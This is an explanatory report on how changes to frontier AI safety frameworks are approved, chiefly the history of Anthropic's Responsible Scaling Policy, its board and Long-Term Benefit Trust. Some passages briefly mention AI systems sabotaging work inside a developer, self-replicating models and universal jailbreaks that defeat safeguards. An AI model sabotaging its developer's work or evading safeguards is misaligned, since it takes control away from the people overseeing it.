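# Who approves changes to frontier AI safety frameworks: boards, trusts and internal councils at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

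## What are these frameworks, and what does approving a change mean?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document written by a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. It sets out which catastrophic risks the company tests for, what level of danger calls for stronger protections, and who in the company decides whether work on a model goes ahead. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and named it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such documents. By December 2025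 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

These frameworks change often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in its changelog, five of them from 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework, the latest from April 2026.

### What a framework contains

The first version of the Preparedness Framework clearly shows the usual parts. OpenAI (2023) graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model counted as high in cybersecurity if, for instance, it could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them without human help. It counted as critical if it could produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws across all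 software. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. One team ran the tests, an advisory group assessed the evidence, the company's leadership decided, and the board of directors could overrule that decision.

A revision can change any of these parts. It can drop a category of risk, move a threshold, weaken the response when a model crosses it, or change who decides, which also determines who will approve the next revision. It can also change how firm a promise is. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP lists capability thresholds beside two columns of protections. The first contains the company's own plans, and the second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Moving a sentence from the first column to the second would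 greatly weaken Anthropic's commitment, even if the wording stayed the same.

All twelve companies in METR's comparison provided for updating their frameworks. Eight set conditions under which they would halt the development of a model.

### Why developers revise them

Companies sometimes revise their frameworks because of experience or law. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had pushed teams to run frequent tests when they could have been improving their methods. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 calls for an early update if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy "has been materially undermined". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes alongside it, has almost the same wording, which suggests that Google drafted its clause with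 the code in mind. New law does not always lead to an amendment, though, and Anthropic keeps its statutory duties in separate documents.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the largest revision so far. Until February 2026, it described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, accept that this collective action problem is real but think Anthropic could have kept more commitments that did not depend on its rivals.

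A company may also revise its framework when a model is about to cross one of its thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dated from 2023. A text nearly three years old may well be out of date. But the thresholds were also constraining OpenAI's work. Earlier that month it had paused some of its work on an unreleased model that might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. If a company can rewrite a limit at the moment it applies, the limit only describes what the company currently intends to do.

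Approval rules address this problem by allowing changes to the text only with the agreement of someone other than the people the limit is about to stop.

There are serious reasons not to make frameworks hard to change. Nobody in 2023 knew where the thresholds belonged, and OpenAI called its own estimates "speculative". In 2024 Anthropic found one approval step unworkable and stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, saying that its best tests changed too often for the board to pre-approve them. Rigid text can also create bad incentives. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued its old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since the declaration would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will follow, and that frameworks have to evolve.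 They also report that some people who had taken the pause commitment as binding now trust the company less.

The timing of a revision doesn't show whether it is a correction or an evasion, because a developer learns most about whether a threshold was sensible in the months before a model reaches it. To tell the two apart, an approver needs different incentives from management's and enough information to judge the reasons for the change. A veto can hold up a tightening of the framework as easily as a loosening.

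### The ladder of involvement

Companies use different verbs for what boards and committees do with a proposed change, and the differences matter most when somebody objects. In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework has a rule that once a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, the company must stop training it until the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secured against theft by a hostile state. A model now in training will reach that level within weeks, but the security work will take nine more months. Management proposes to amend the rule so that training may continue while the security work is "under way". The board's safety committee votes against the amendment.

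If the rule requires the committee's approval and the committee refuses, the old sentence stays in force and training stops at the threshold. The committee does not have to persuade anyone, though management can come back with a narrower amendment or better evidence. But if management or a board majority friendly to management can replace the committee's members, the refusal may last only until the next round of appointments.

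Under a duty of consultation, management must show the committee a proposed amendment and hear any objection, but can then adopt the amendment anyway. Consultation delays the change somewhat, may leave a written record, and may lead management to revise the draft. A committee member who objects can also resign. The duty has more effect if the committee sees the draft before management has decided, and if management must answer objections in writing, but companies seldom specify either in writing.

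Oversight lets the committee see the amendment, question it and demand documents. To stop the change, the committee needs a separate power, such as the right to dismiss the chief executive or the right to reverse management's decisions, which OpenAI gave its board in 2023. A power to reverse is similar to a veto, except that the amendment stands if the committee does nothing. If the committee's approval is required, its inaction blocks the amendment.

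The weakest form of oversight is notification after the fact. The committee learns of the new sentence at its next briefing, when it is already in force and training has continued. The committee can still ask management to restore the old rule, but by then the company has already paid for and trained the more capable model.

The same body can have different levels of authority over different kinds of decisions. Under Anthropic's RSP, the board approves changes to the policy, and the company consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company that elects a majority of the board. For the choice of outside reviewers, the Trust approves and the company consults the board. For most of the company's periodic risk reports, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, then inform both bodies.

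Some clauses call only for review, which doesn't match any rung. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer "reviews" updates to the company's framework before adoption, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to Google's. As METR quotes them, neither clause specifies whether a reviewer can block a change. Without a stated power to do so, review amounts to oversight.

### Amendment, decision and exception

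Amending a framework means changing its text for every later model. Deciding under a framework means applying the existing text, for example by finding that a model has crossed a threshold and halting its training. An exception allows something the text would otherwise forbid in a single case, without changing the text.

The same pressure can lead to a decision, an exception or an amendment. Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It could keep its pause commitment and pause, which is a decision under the policy. It could keep the commitment and invoke an "escape clause" in a footnote, which is an exception. Or it could delete the commitment, which is an amendment and is what Anthropic did. In 2023 the escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing global catastrophe.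 Anthropic later made exceptions easier by amending the policy, and the second version extended the clause to cases in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

A veto over amendments protects little if management can grant exceptions by itself. In the invented case, a chief executive with that power could leave the sentence about model weights unchanged and exempt the one model from it. Conversely, a body may only be consulted on amendments but hold a veto over certain decisions, as Anthropic's Trust does. The Trust and the board must both approve a risk report when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

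News coverage tends to conflate these acts, as it did with OpenAI's announcements of August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra, an unreleased model that might meet the critical level for cybersecurity, and was holding back its largest planned training run of one kind. Those were decisions about particular work, while the plan to revise the Preparedness Framework, reported in the same article, is an amendment. The pauses are evidence of caution about Astra, but they don't show who must agree to the new text.

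Anthropic amended its threshold for automated AI research four months before it decided that the threshold had been met. It treats the threshold as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute to automation. The July 2026 amendment clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. The declaration is evidence against the suspicion that the amendment was a way of never reaching the threshold, but it does not show who scrutinised the July wording.

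A developer can also change its plans without changing its framework if it keeps them in a companion document. The RSP's summary of Anthropic's own plan draws partly on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company describes as subject to change. The approval clause covers "changes to the RSP" and does not mention the Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company removed a goal on testing its own safeguards after completing it. Anthropic could weaken a goal through the same process, though it has promised to report changes and to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

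### Questions to put to an approval clause

*Who proposes the change?* If only executives may propose changes, a board with a veto can keep the existing text but cannot use the amendment clause to tighten it. The technology group G42 gives the right to propose changes to a governance board of four of its own officials, including the general counsel.

At G42, the Executive Leadership Committee approves changes to the framework. This is full approval, but it is management approving a proposal from management. Magic, a developer of coding models, requires its board of directors to approve any raising of its thresholds, with input from outside security and safety advisers. Who appoints and removes the members of the deciding body, and whether those members profit from the change, matters more than what the body is called.

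Rules differ in which changes they cover. The clause that METR quotes from Magic covers only changes to thresholds and the benchmarks used to measure them. Californian law attaches duties to a "material modification", and the company normally makes the first judgement about what is material. That judgement can be difficult. Anthropic described its April 2026 revision as "mostly clarificatory" but also acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's clause covers every change, so the description did not affect who had to approve the revision. Under a rule that covered only material changes, it could have determined whether anyone outside management saw the new threshold beforehand.

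*What does the company publish, and when?* The least a company can publish is the new text with a date. A changelog adds what changed and sometimes why. Microsoft commits to publishing updates as it adopts them "where appropriate", so it could make some changes without publishing them. Even when readers can compare the old and new wording, they can't tell whether the approving body changed anything without seeing the draft it received, its objections and its vote.

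## Who must approve changes to Anthropic's policy?

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose the changes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only gives its view on them. The Trust's influence comes from electing directors, a power it has shared with the company's seven founders since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

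### The amendment clause from 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, it announced that its board had formally approved the policy and would have to approve any change after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit* describes the policy as "a formal directive of its board" and the board as ultimately accountable to the Trust.

Some amendments were compulsory at that time. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and wrote detailed rules only for ASL-2, where it placed its own models, and ASL-3. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Defining a level meant updating the policy, so the board would have held up the training if it had refused to approve the definition. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, though in version 2.2 it still promised to describe the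 safeguards for each danger threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Version 3.0 contains no such duty, so if the board refuses an amendment now, the existing text simply stays in force.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, "in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust". The clause has kept this form since at least May 2025. Anthropic's notes on versions 2.1 and 2.2 mention no change to the wording, so it probably dates from October 2024, when Anthropic rewrote its governance procedures in version 2.0.

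The 2023 announcement put consultation before approval, but the clause's phrase "in consultation with" does not specify the order. The trustees could therefore give their views at the same meeting where the board votes. No version of the clause commits Anthropic to giving the trustees a minimum time to review the draft, answering their objections in writing or publishing their views.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the same rules on who proposes changes, who approves them and who is consulted, but loosened the rule on publication. Under version 2.2, the company had to update the public text "before any changes take effect". Since February 2026, it may publish on the day a change takes effect. Outsiders are therefore no longer guaranteed to see a new rule before it applies, although the old wording set no minimum notice period. Anthropic also cut the words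 "to the Board of Directors" from the officer's duty to propose updates, but this seems to have no effect because the board still approves every change.

The clause has the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4. It moved from seventh to eighth in the list of governance measures because Anthropic added an item on briefing the Trust.

The clause does not require a special majority for the board's vote or stop the chief executive from voting as a director on an amendment he has proposed, leaving both matters to ordinary company procedure. It also gives directors no right to propose amendments, so a board that wanted a stricter policy would have to persuade, instruct or replace the chief executive.

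### Small edits, interpretation and companion documents

The policy has no separate approval process for small edits, so on paper correcting a typo requires the same approval as deleting a commitment. Anthropic's version numbering is consistent with that reading. In May 2025 it released version 2.2, which changed only one footnote, to exclude more kinds of malicious insider from the attackers its security had to withstand. In July 2026 it included typo and formatting corrections in version 3.4, along with larger changes.

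Management can still change how the policy works in practice without amending the text, because the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret it. Version 2.2 stated that where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive and try to clear up the ambiguity in the next update.

Anthropic had already changed some of its tests before amending the policy that specified them. The first version of the policy set placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that it replaced those tasks in its 2024 evaluations with tests it believed were better. On one reading, the policy also required an amendment, and Anthropic resolved that ambiguity in version 2.0, after the practice had changed. The episode was harmless by Anthropic's account, but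 it shows how a company can bring its board new wording that describes what its staff are already doing.

Anthropic made a larger change by moving material out of the policy. Version 2.2 included the safeguards in its text. It listed the requirements of the ASL-3 security standard, and Anthropic promised to pause training of a comparable or stronger model until it had met them. Weakening any of this required an amendment. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against people who want to make chemical or biological weapons, but adds that the specifics may change and that it will publish updates in its Risk Reports, which periodically assess the danger its models pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve most of those reports. The wording of the board's right of approval has not changed since 2025, but the policy it applies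 to now contains fewer specific promises.

### The Trust and its share

Anthropic gave the Trust its powers by amending its corporate charter in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company issued a new class of stock, Class T, which only the Trust holds. The stock lets the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect was to rise in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, and to reach a majority within four years in any event. The same amendment added a board seat for the investors in that round and later ones.

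In 2023 Anthropic set the trustees' terms at one year and let them elect their own successors, so that neither management nor investors would choose trustees after the first group. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an account of the revised prospectus, reports that the trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trustees. Class T now consists of a single share, which the trustees vote as a unit.

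Trust-elected directors became a majority of the board in April 2026. Anthropic announced the change together with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The Trust's right to elect directors does not let it run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. It can only replace directors, who can then dismiss him. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, adds that the Trust appoints and advises but does not set strategy in the board's place. Amending the RSP is likewise a decision for the board. Trustees who opposed an amendment could say so when the company consulted them, and they could remove directors who ignored them.

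### Seven seats

The filings of October and November 2026 suggest that the Trust's board majority depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

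Directors owe their duties to the company and need not vote with whoever elected them. But if they did, a contested amendment to the RSP would have three votes for and three against, and the seventh director would decide it. The Trust could replace its own three directors at will and still be one vote short of a majority. The founders could put an ally in the seventh seat only if the Trust nominated that person, but once someone friendly to them held the seat, their committee could block that director's removal. If the seventh seat were empty, a three-to-three vote would leave the old text in force, under the usual rule that a tied motion fails.

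The board includes at least two executives, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report on the October filing, names three directors from outside the company. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up a new safety and risk committee.

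That committee has no executives on it, so it would be suited to examining a proposed amendment. But KSL lists only its members, not its duties, and the RSP's amendment clause mentions only the board. Unless the committee's charter gives them more power, its members have two votes on an amendment and no separate power to delay it.

Daniela Amodei, a founder, also sits on the nominating committee. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors for that work. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from the requirement. The exemption lets her help decide who fills the one seat that the Trust cannot fill alone.

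### The founders' 50.1%

The seven co-founders hold their voting power through Founder LLC, a company that owns the only share of Class F stock. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that this share carries 50.1% of the total vote on important matters put to stockholders, including the election of some directors. That percentage stays the same even if Anthropic issues more ordinary shares, known as Class A.

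Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the LLC votes, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei therefore does not control the 50.1% by himself. Libnanews explains that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote.

Stockholders do not vote on the RSP, so the founders' majority gives them no direct say over an amendment. It does give them indirect influence, because they can choose the three directors whom stockholders elect and defeat stockholder proposals. For example, an investor resolution asking the board to restore the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in version 3.0 would fail unless the founders supported it.

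Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. It warns investors that pursuing this purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Directors would therefore have some legal protection whether they rejected a commercially motivated loosening of the RSP or approved a loosening because they believed that keeping pace with rivals served the public better, which is roughly Anthropic's argument for version 3.0.

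### What the Trust can approve

The Trust is only consulted on amendments to the policy, but it has stronger powers over some decisions made under it. The table shows how version 3.4 divides authority.

| Matter | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the RSP | Propose | Approves | Gives its view |
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve | Receives it afterwards | Receives it afterwards |
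| Risk Report that depends heavily on marginal risk | Approve | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Company selects | Gives its view | Approves |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Company must arrange it if the Trust asks | No stated role | Can require it |
| Finding that a public report is significantly redacted | Either can make it | Can make it | Can make it |
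| Substantiated breach with a material safety risk | Company investigates | Company notifies it | No stated role |

The two rows on outside review date mostly from version 3.2, of April 2026. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about reviewers. Version 3.2 let the Trust approve them and request a review of all or part of a report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there, and they receive a nearly unredacted version of the report. The Trust's approval has some practical value because a company that chose its own reviewers could favour lenient ones. The Trust can also obtain expert criticism of management's reasoning, which its five members, as partial outsiders, would struggle to produce themselves.

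Version 3.2 also requires the company to brief the Trust regularly on model training, tests, protections and risk analysis. The required topics do not include proposed amendments to the RSP, so only the consultation clause gives the trustees a right to hear about those.

Since version 3.0, the Trust has been able to find, on its own, that a report is significantly redacted, meaning that the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic must commission an external review if such a report covers "highly capable" models, which are those that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has already declared that threshold met, so this provision may soon matter.

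The Trust and the board have, however, lost some influence over ordinary decisions. Under version 2.2, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer found that the safeguards for a dangerous model were adequate, they had to share the decision with both bodies "before moving forward". Since version 3.0, they instead share a Risk Report with both bodies promptly after approving it.

### Marginal risk

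The Trust's clearest veto concerns marginal risk, the danger that Anthropic's models add to what competitors' models already pose. In a hypothetical case, the models already in use create a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack next year, and a new Anthropic model would raise it to 5.2%. Few people would accept the absolute risk of 5.2%, but the marginal risk of 0.2 percentage points sounds tolerable.

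Other developers can do the same subtraction. If an attacker needs only one capable, poorly protected model and five companies offer one, withdrawing any single model barely lowers the risk. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, even though the five together produce the entire 5% risk. The argument is sound for one company's choice at one moment, but it gives no company a reason to stop.

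Anthropic once rejected the argument that it could relax protections because rivals had released equally dangerous models. It wrote in a footnote to the first version of its policy that a catastrophic risk from other models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. The footnote allowed the company to relax protections for other reasons, such as improved defences against biological attacks.

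Anthropic abandoned that position when it widened its escape clause to cover rivals without equivalent safeguards. In version 2.2, the escape clause is a footnote to the amendment clause. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The footnote's placement suggests that Anthropic would have lowered the safeguards by amending the policy, so the board would have approved the change and the Trust would only have been consulted.

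Version 3.0 moved the marginal risk argument from a footnote about unusual circumstances to the Risk Reports, making it an ordinary part of how Anthropic justifies its work. Anthropic can now rely on the argument without changing the policy, and needs the double approval only if the analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In those cases the Trust has a veto, whereas before it only gave advice.

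When the industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic needs the Trust's approval if marginal grounds play a "major" role in its justification for going ahead. If it relies on them even "partly", it must publish extra material, including a comparison with competitors' capabilities and protections and an account of what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The policy does not specify who decides whether the role was major, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. Management could therefore describe marginal risk as a supporting consideration and approve the report without the Trust. The Trust would receive the report afterwards, with the internal feedback on it, and could request an outside review, but management might already have acted on the decision by then.

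### Who can change the Trust

The Trust's role in amending the RSP and its powers over reviewers and marginal risk come from the RSP itself, so the board could remove them by amending the policy after consulting the Trust. The Trust's right to elect directors has stronger protection because it comes from the company's charter and the rights attached to the Class T share.

From the start, Anthropic let stockholders intervene against the trustees if enough of them agreed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the arrangement, describes a supermajority requirement that protects stockholders' interests and becomes harder to meet over time. The designers called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment" and expected to learn from its first years, when mistakes would be easier to correct. They wanted firmer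 commitment as the technology grew more powerful.

The size of that supermajority matters because a few large investors could meet some thresholds but not others. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the worry that anyone who saw the governing document would conclude the Trust had no real power.

A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found more protection than its writer had feared in the charter that applied before the share offering. On the writer's reading, the Class T stock would exist until the Trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away its holder's power before then. The writer had suspected that an amendment to another article could get around this, but concluded that the charter prevented it. Anthropic also had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before any sale or transfer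 of stock that carried half or more of the votes, though the writer would have preferred a threshold of 2%. The writer admitted that the overall reading "seems crazy", and it is hard to reconcile with the stockholders' supermajority unless that mechanism applies only to the agreement that governs the Trust and not to the share.

For its public offering, Anthropic created Class E stock in addition to the founders' Class F share. Class E stock gives employees votes on a limited set of matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Amazon and Google hold stock that normally carries no vote. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration document by the blogger thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On this reading, the people best placed to override the Trust work at Anthropic, whereas the 2023 safeguard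 was for the benefit of stockholders generally.

Libnanews confirms that the Class T share has its own amendment conditions but does not give the majority they require. That figure would show how much the founders depend on employees' support, and so how easily Anthropic's leaders could sideline the trustees in a conflict.

The founders' privilege can lapse. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes back the Class F share without payment after another 450 days. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time. The Trust would keep its right to elect directors, while Class A holders would fill the remaining seats and decide other general questions. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by outside investors to take it over.

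## How were Anthropic's revisions approved?

Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. There is a public account of the board's vote only for version 3.0, which the directors approved unanimously, according to TIME magazine. For the other seven revisions, Anthropic has published what it changed and usually why, but neither the policy's changelog nor the company's page of policy updates records a board vote or the advice of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

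The policy required the board to approve each revision, and there is no sign that Anthropic made one without that approval. The board probably approved all eight revisions, and the company probably consulted the trustees. Both conclusions are inferred from the policy's rule rather than from records of meetings, and they don't show whether a director or trustee ever got a draft changed.

Most of the revisions loosened some commitments and tightened others.

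| Version | Loosened | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive alone no longer triggers stronger safeguards; full tests come less often | Threshold for automated AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next safety level in advance | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
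| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by staff with access to the systems that process model weights | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Commitment to pause; future security against state attackers | Risk Reports; public safety goals; a category for sabotage by AI systems |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Stricter reading of what counts as automated AI research | Statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
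| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Trust's powers over outside review |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Models must be more capable to meet the threshold for novel weapons | The same threshold covers less destructive weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Still stricter test for automated AI research; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Disclosure of each redaction |

### Version 2.0 and the rules Anthropic had missed

Version 2.0 changed most parts of the 2023 policy. The first version required ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it described in detail, for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. Under version 2.0, that ability led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought such models needed ASL-3. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly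 advance AI development, because they might speed up progress beyond Anthropic's ability to test for danger.

Anthropic also published a review of how well it had followed the old policy and listed four lapses. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.

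In version 2.0, Anthropic lengthened the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts. A company may well learn that a rule is unworkable by failing to keep it. But management had found all four lapses, judged that each posed minimal risk and proposed the new wording. A director who wanted to test that judgement needed another source of information, and Anthropic mentions none in its review.

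### Version 2.1

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The existing threshold covered models that could help people who have basic technical training. The new one covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.

Anthropic also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would meet the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In version 2.2, Anthropic quantified that acceleration as two years of growth in effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, in a single year. It estimated that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so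 two years of growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

These additions made the policy more specific about future dangers, but Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before it had models at the level below. It argued that thresholds do not come in neat groups, so defining a whole level at once added needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic's web page described the revision as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. The changelog in the policy document covers both.

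### Version 2.2 and the insider threat

The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop attackers from stealing a model's weights. In May 2025, Version 2.2 changed one footnote about which attackers the standard covers. The standard had covered Anthropic's employees except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. With the change, Anthropic excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

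The footnote defines sophistication by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and any other employee is a basic insider. Suppose an engineer who maintains those systems decides to sell the weights to a criminal gang. Anthropic had to be highly protected against her under the old wording, because she is not working for a state, but the new wording excludes her because her job gives her access. The standard still covers criminal gangs. It also still covers an accountant who tries the same theft, though he would find it much harder without the engineer's access.

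Anthropic gave different reasons for its two relevant thresholds. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that defeats the safeguards generally, whereas Anthropic said only a relatively small number of employees could steal a model. For automated research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

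The argument about automated research follows from its assumptions. The argument about weapons is weaker, because one thief can publish the weights and give everyone a copy without safeguards. Having few employees who could steal the weights makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit the harm. Anthropic may have been right that a jailbreak was much more likely than a theft, but it did not publish an estimate of either risk.

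Days after the revision took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company's modelling suggested Opus 4 might help someone make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied the protections as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

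The timing matters because missing the standard had serious consequences under version 2.2. If Anthropic could not meet it immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve only interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not enough, Anthropic would have to withdraw the model from use or, if the shortfall was in security, delete its weights. It would also have to pause training of comparable models.

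Anthropic has not said in its notes on the revision whether it met the earlier wording of the standard. If it did not, the amendment removed an obstacle to the release; otherwise, it only brought the text into line with what the company thought necessary. In October 2024, Anthropic had described non-binding plans to end standing access to model weights and to grant temporary access only with approval. It was therefore working on the risk from staff with privileged access, but the new footnote let it meet ASL-3 without showing that it was highly protected against them.

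At the time, the Trust had little power to back up its advice on amendments. Obsolete cited an earlier TIME report that the trustees would choose three of five directors by November 2024. But in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors, and directors elected by the Trust did not become a majority until April 2026.

### The dispute over ASL-4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete pointed out that the company had not kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force still did not fully define ASL-4, yet Anthropic announced that it had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard".

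A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the company had originally also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show that a model was getting close to those thresholds.

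Each side was partly right. In version 2.2, Anthropic did describe the abilities it expected to require ASL-4. For weapons, this meant a model that could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic could test whether Claude Opus 4 fell below that threshold without knowing what the ASL-4 safeguards would be, so its claim to have ruled out the need for them was coherent. But it had left the safeguards for "a future update" and had not specified the warning tests. If it had, outsiders could have checked its conclusion against tests it had chosen before it knew the results.

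The two sides also disagreed about how openly Anthropic had dropped the promise. Obsolete first wrote that the version history did not mention the change, then corrected the article to say that a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. The changelog in version 2.2, which took effect before the release, also states the decision plainly. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but not where most readers would look. Its spokesperson may have added to the confusion by pointing to October 2024, because the changelog lists the decision under March 2025.

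Obsolete then asked what a commitment means if a company can reverse it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, said the company had "a defined process" for changes, and quoted the clause on board approval and consultation with the Trust.

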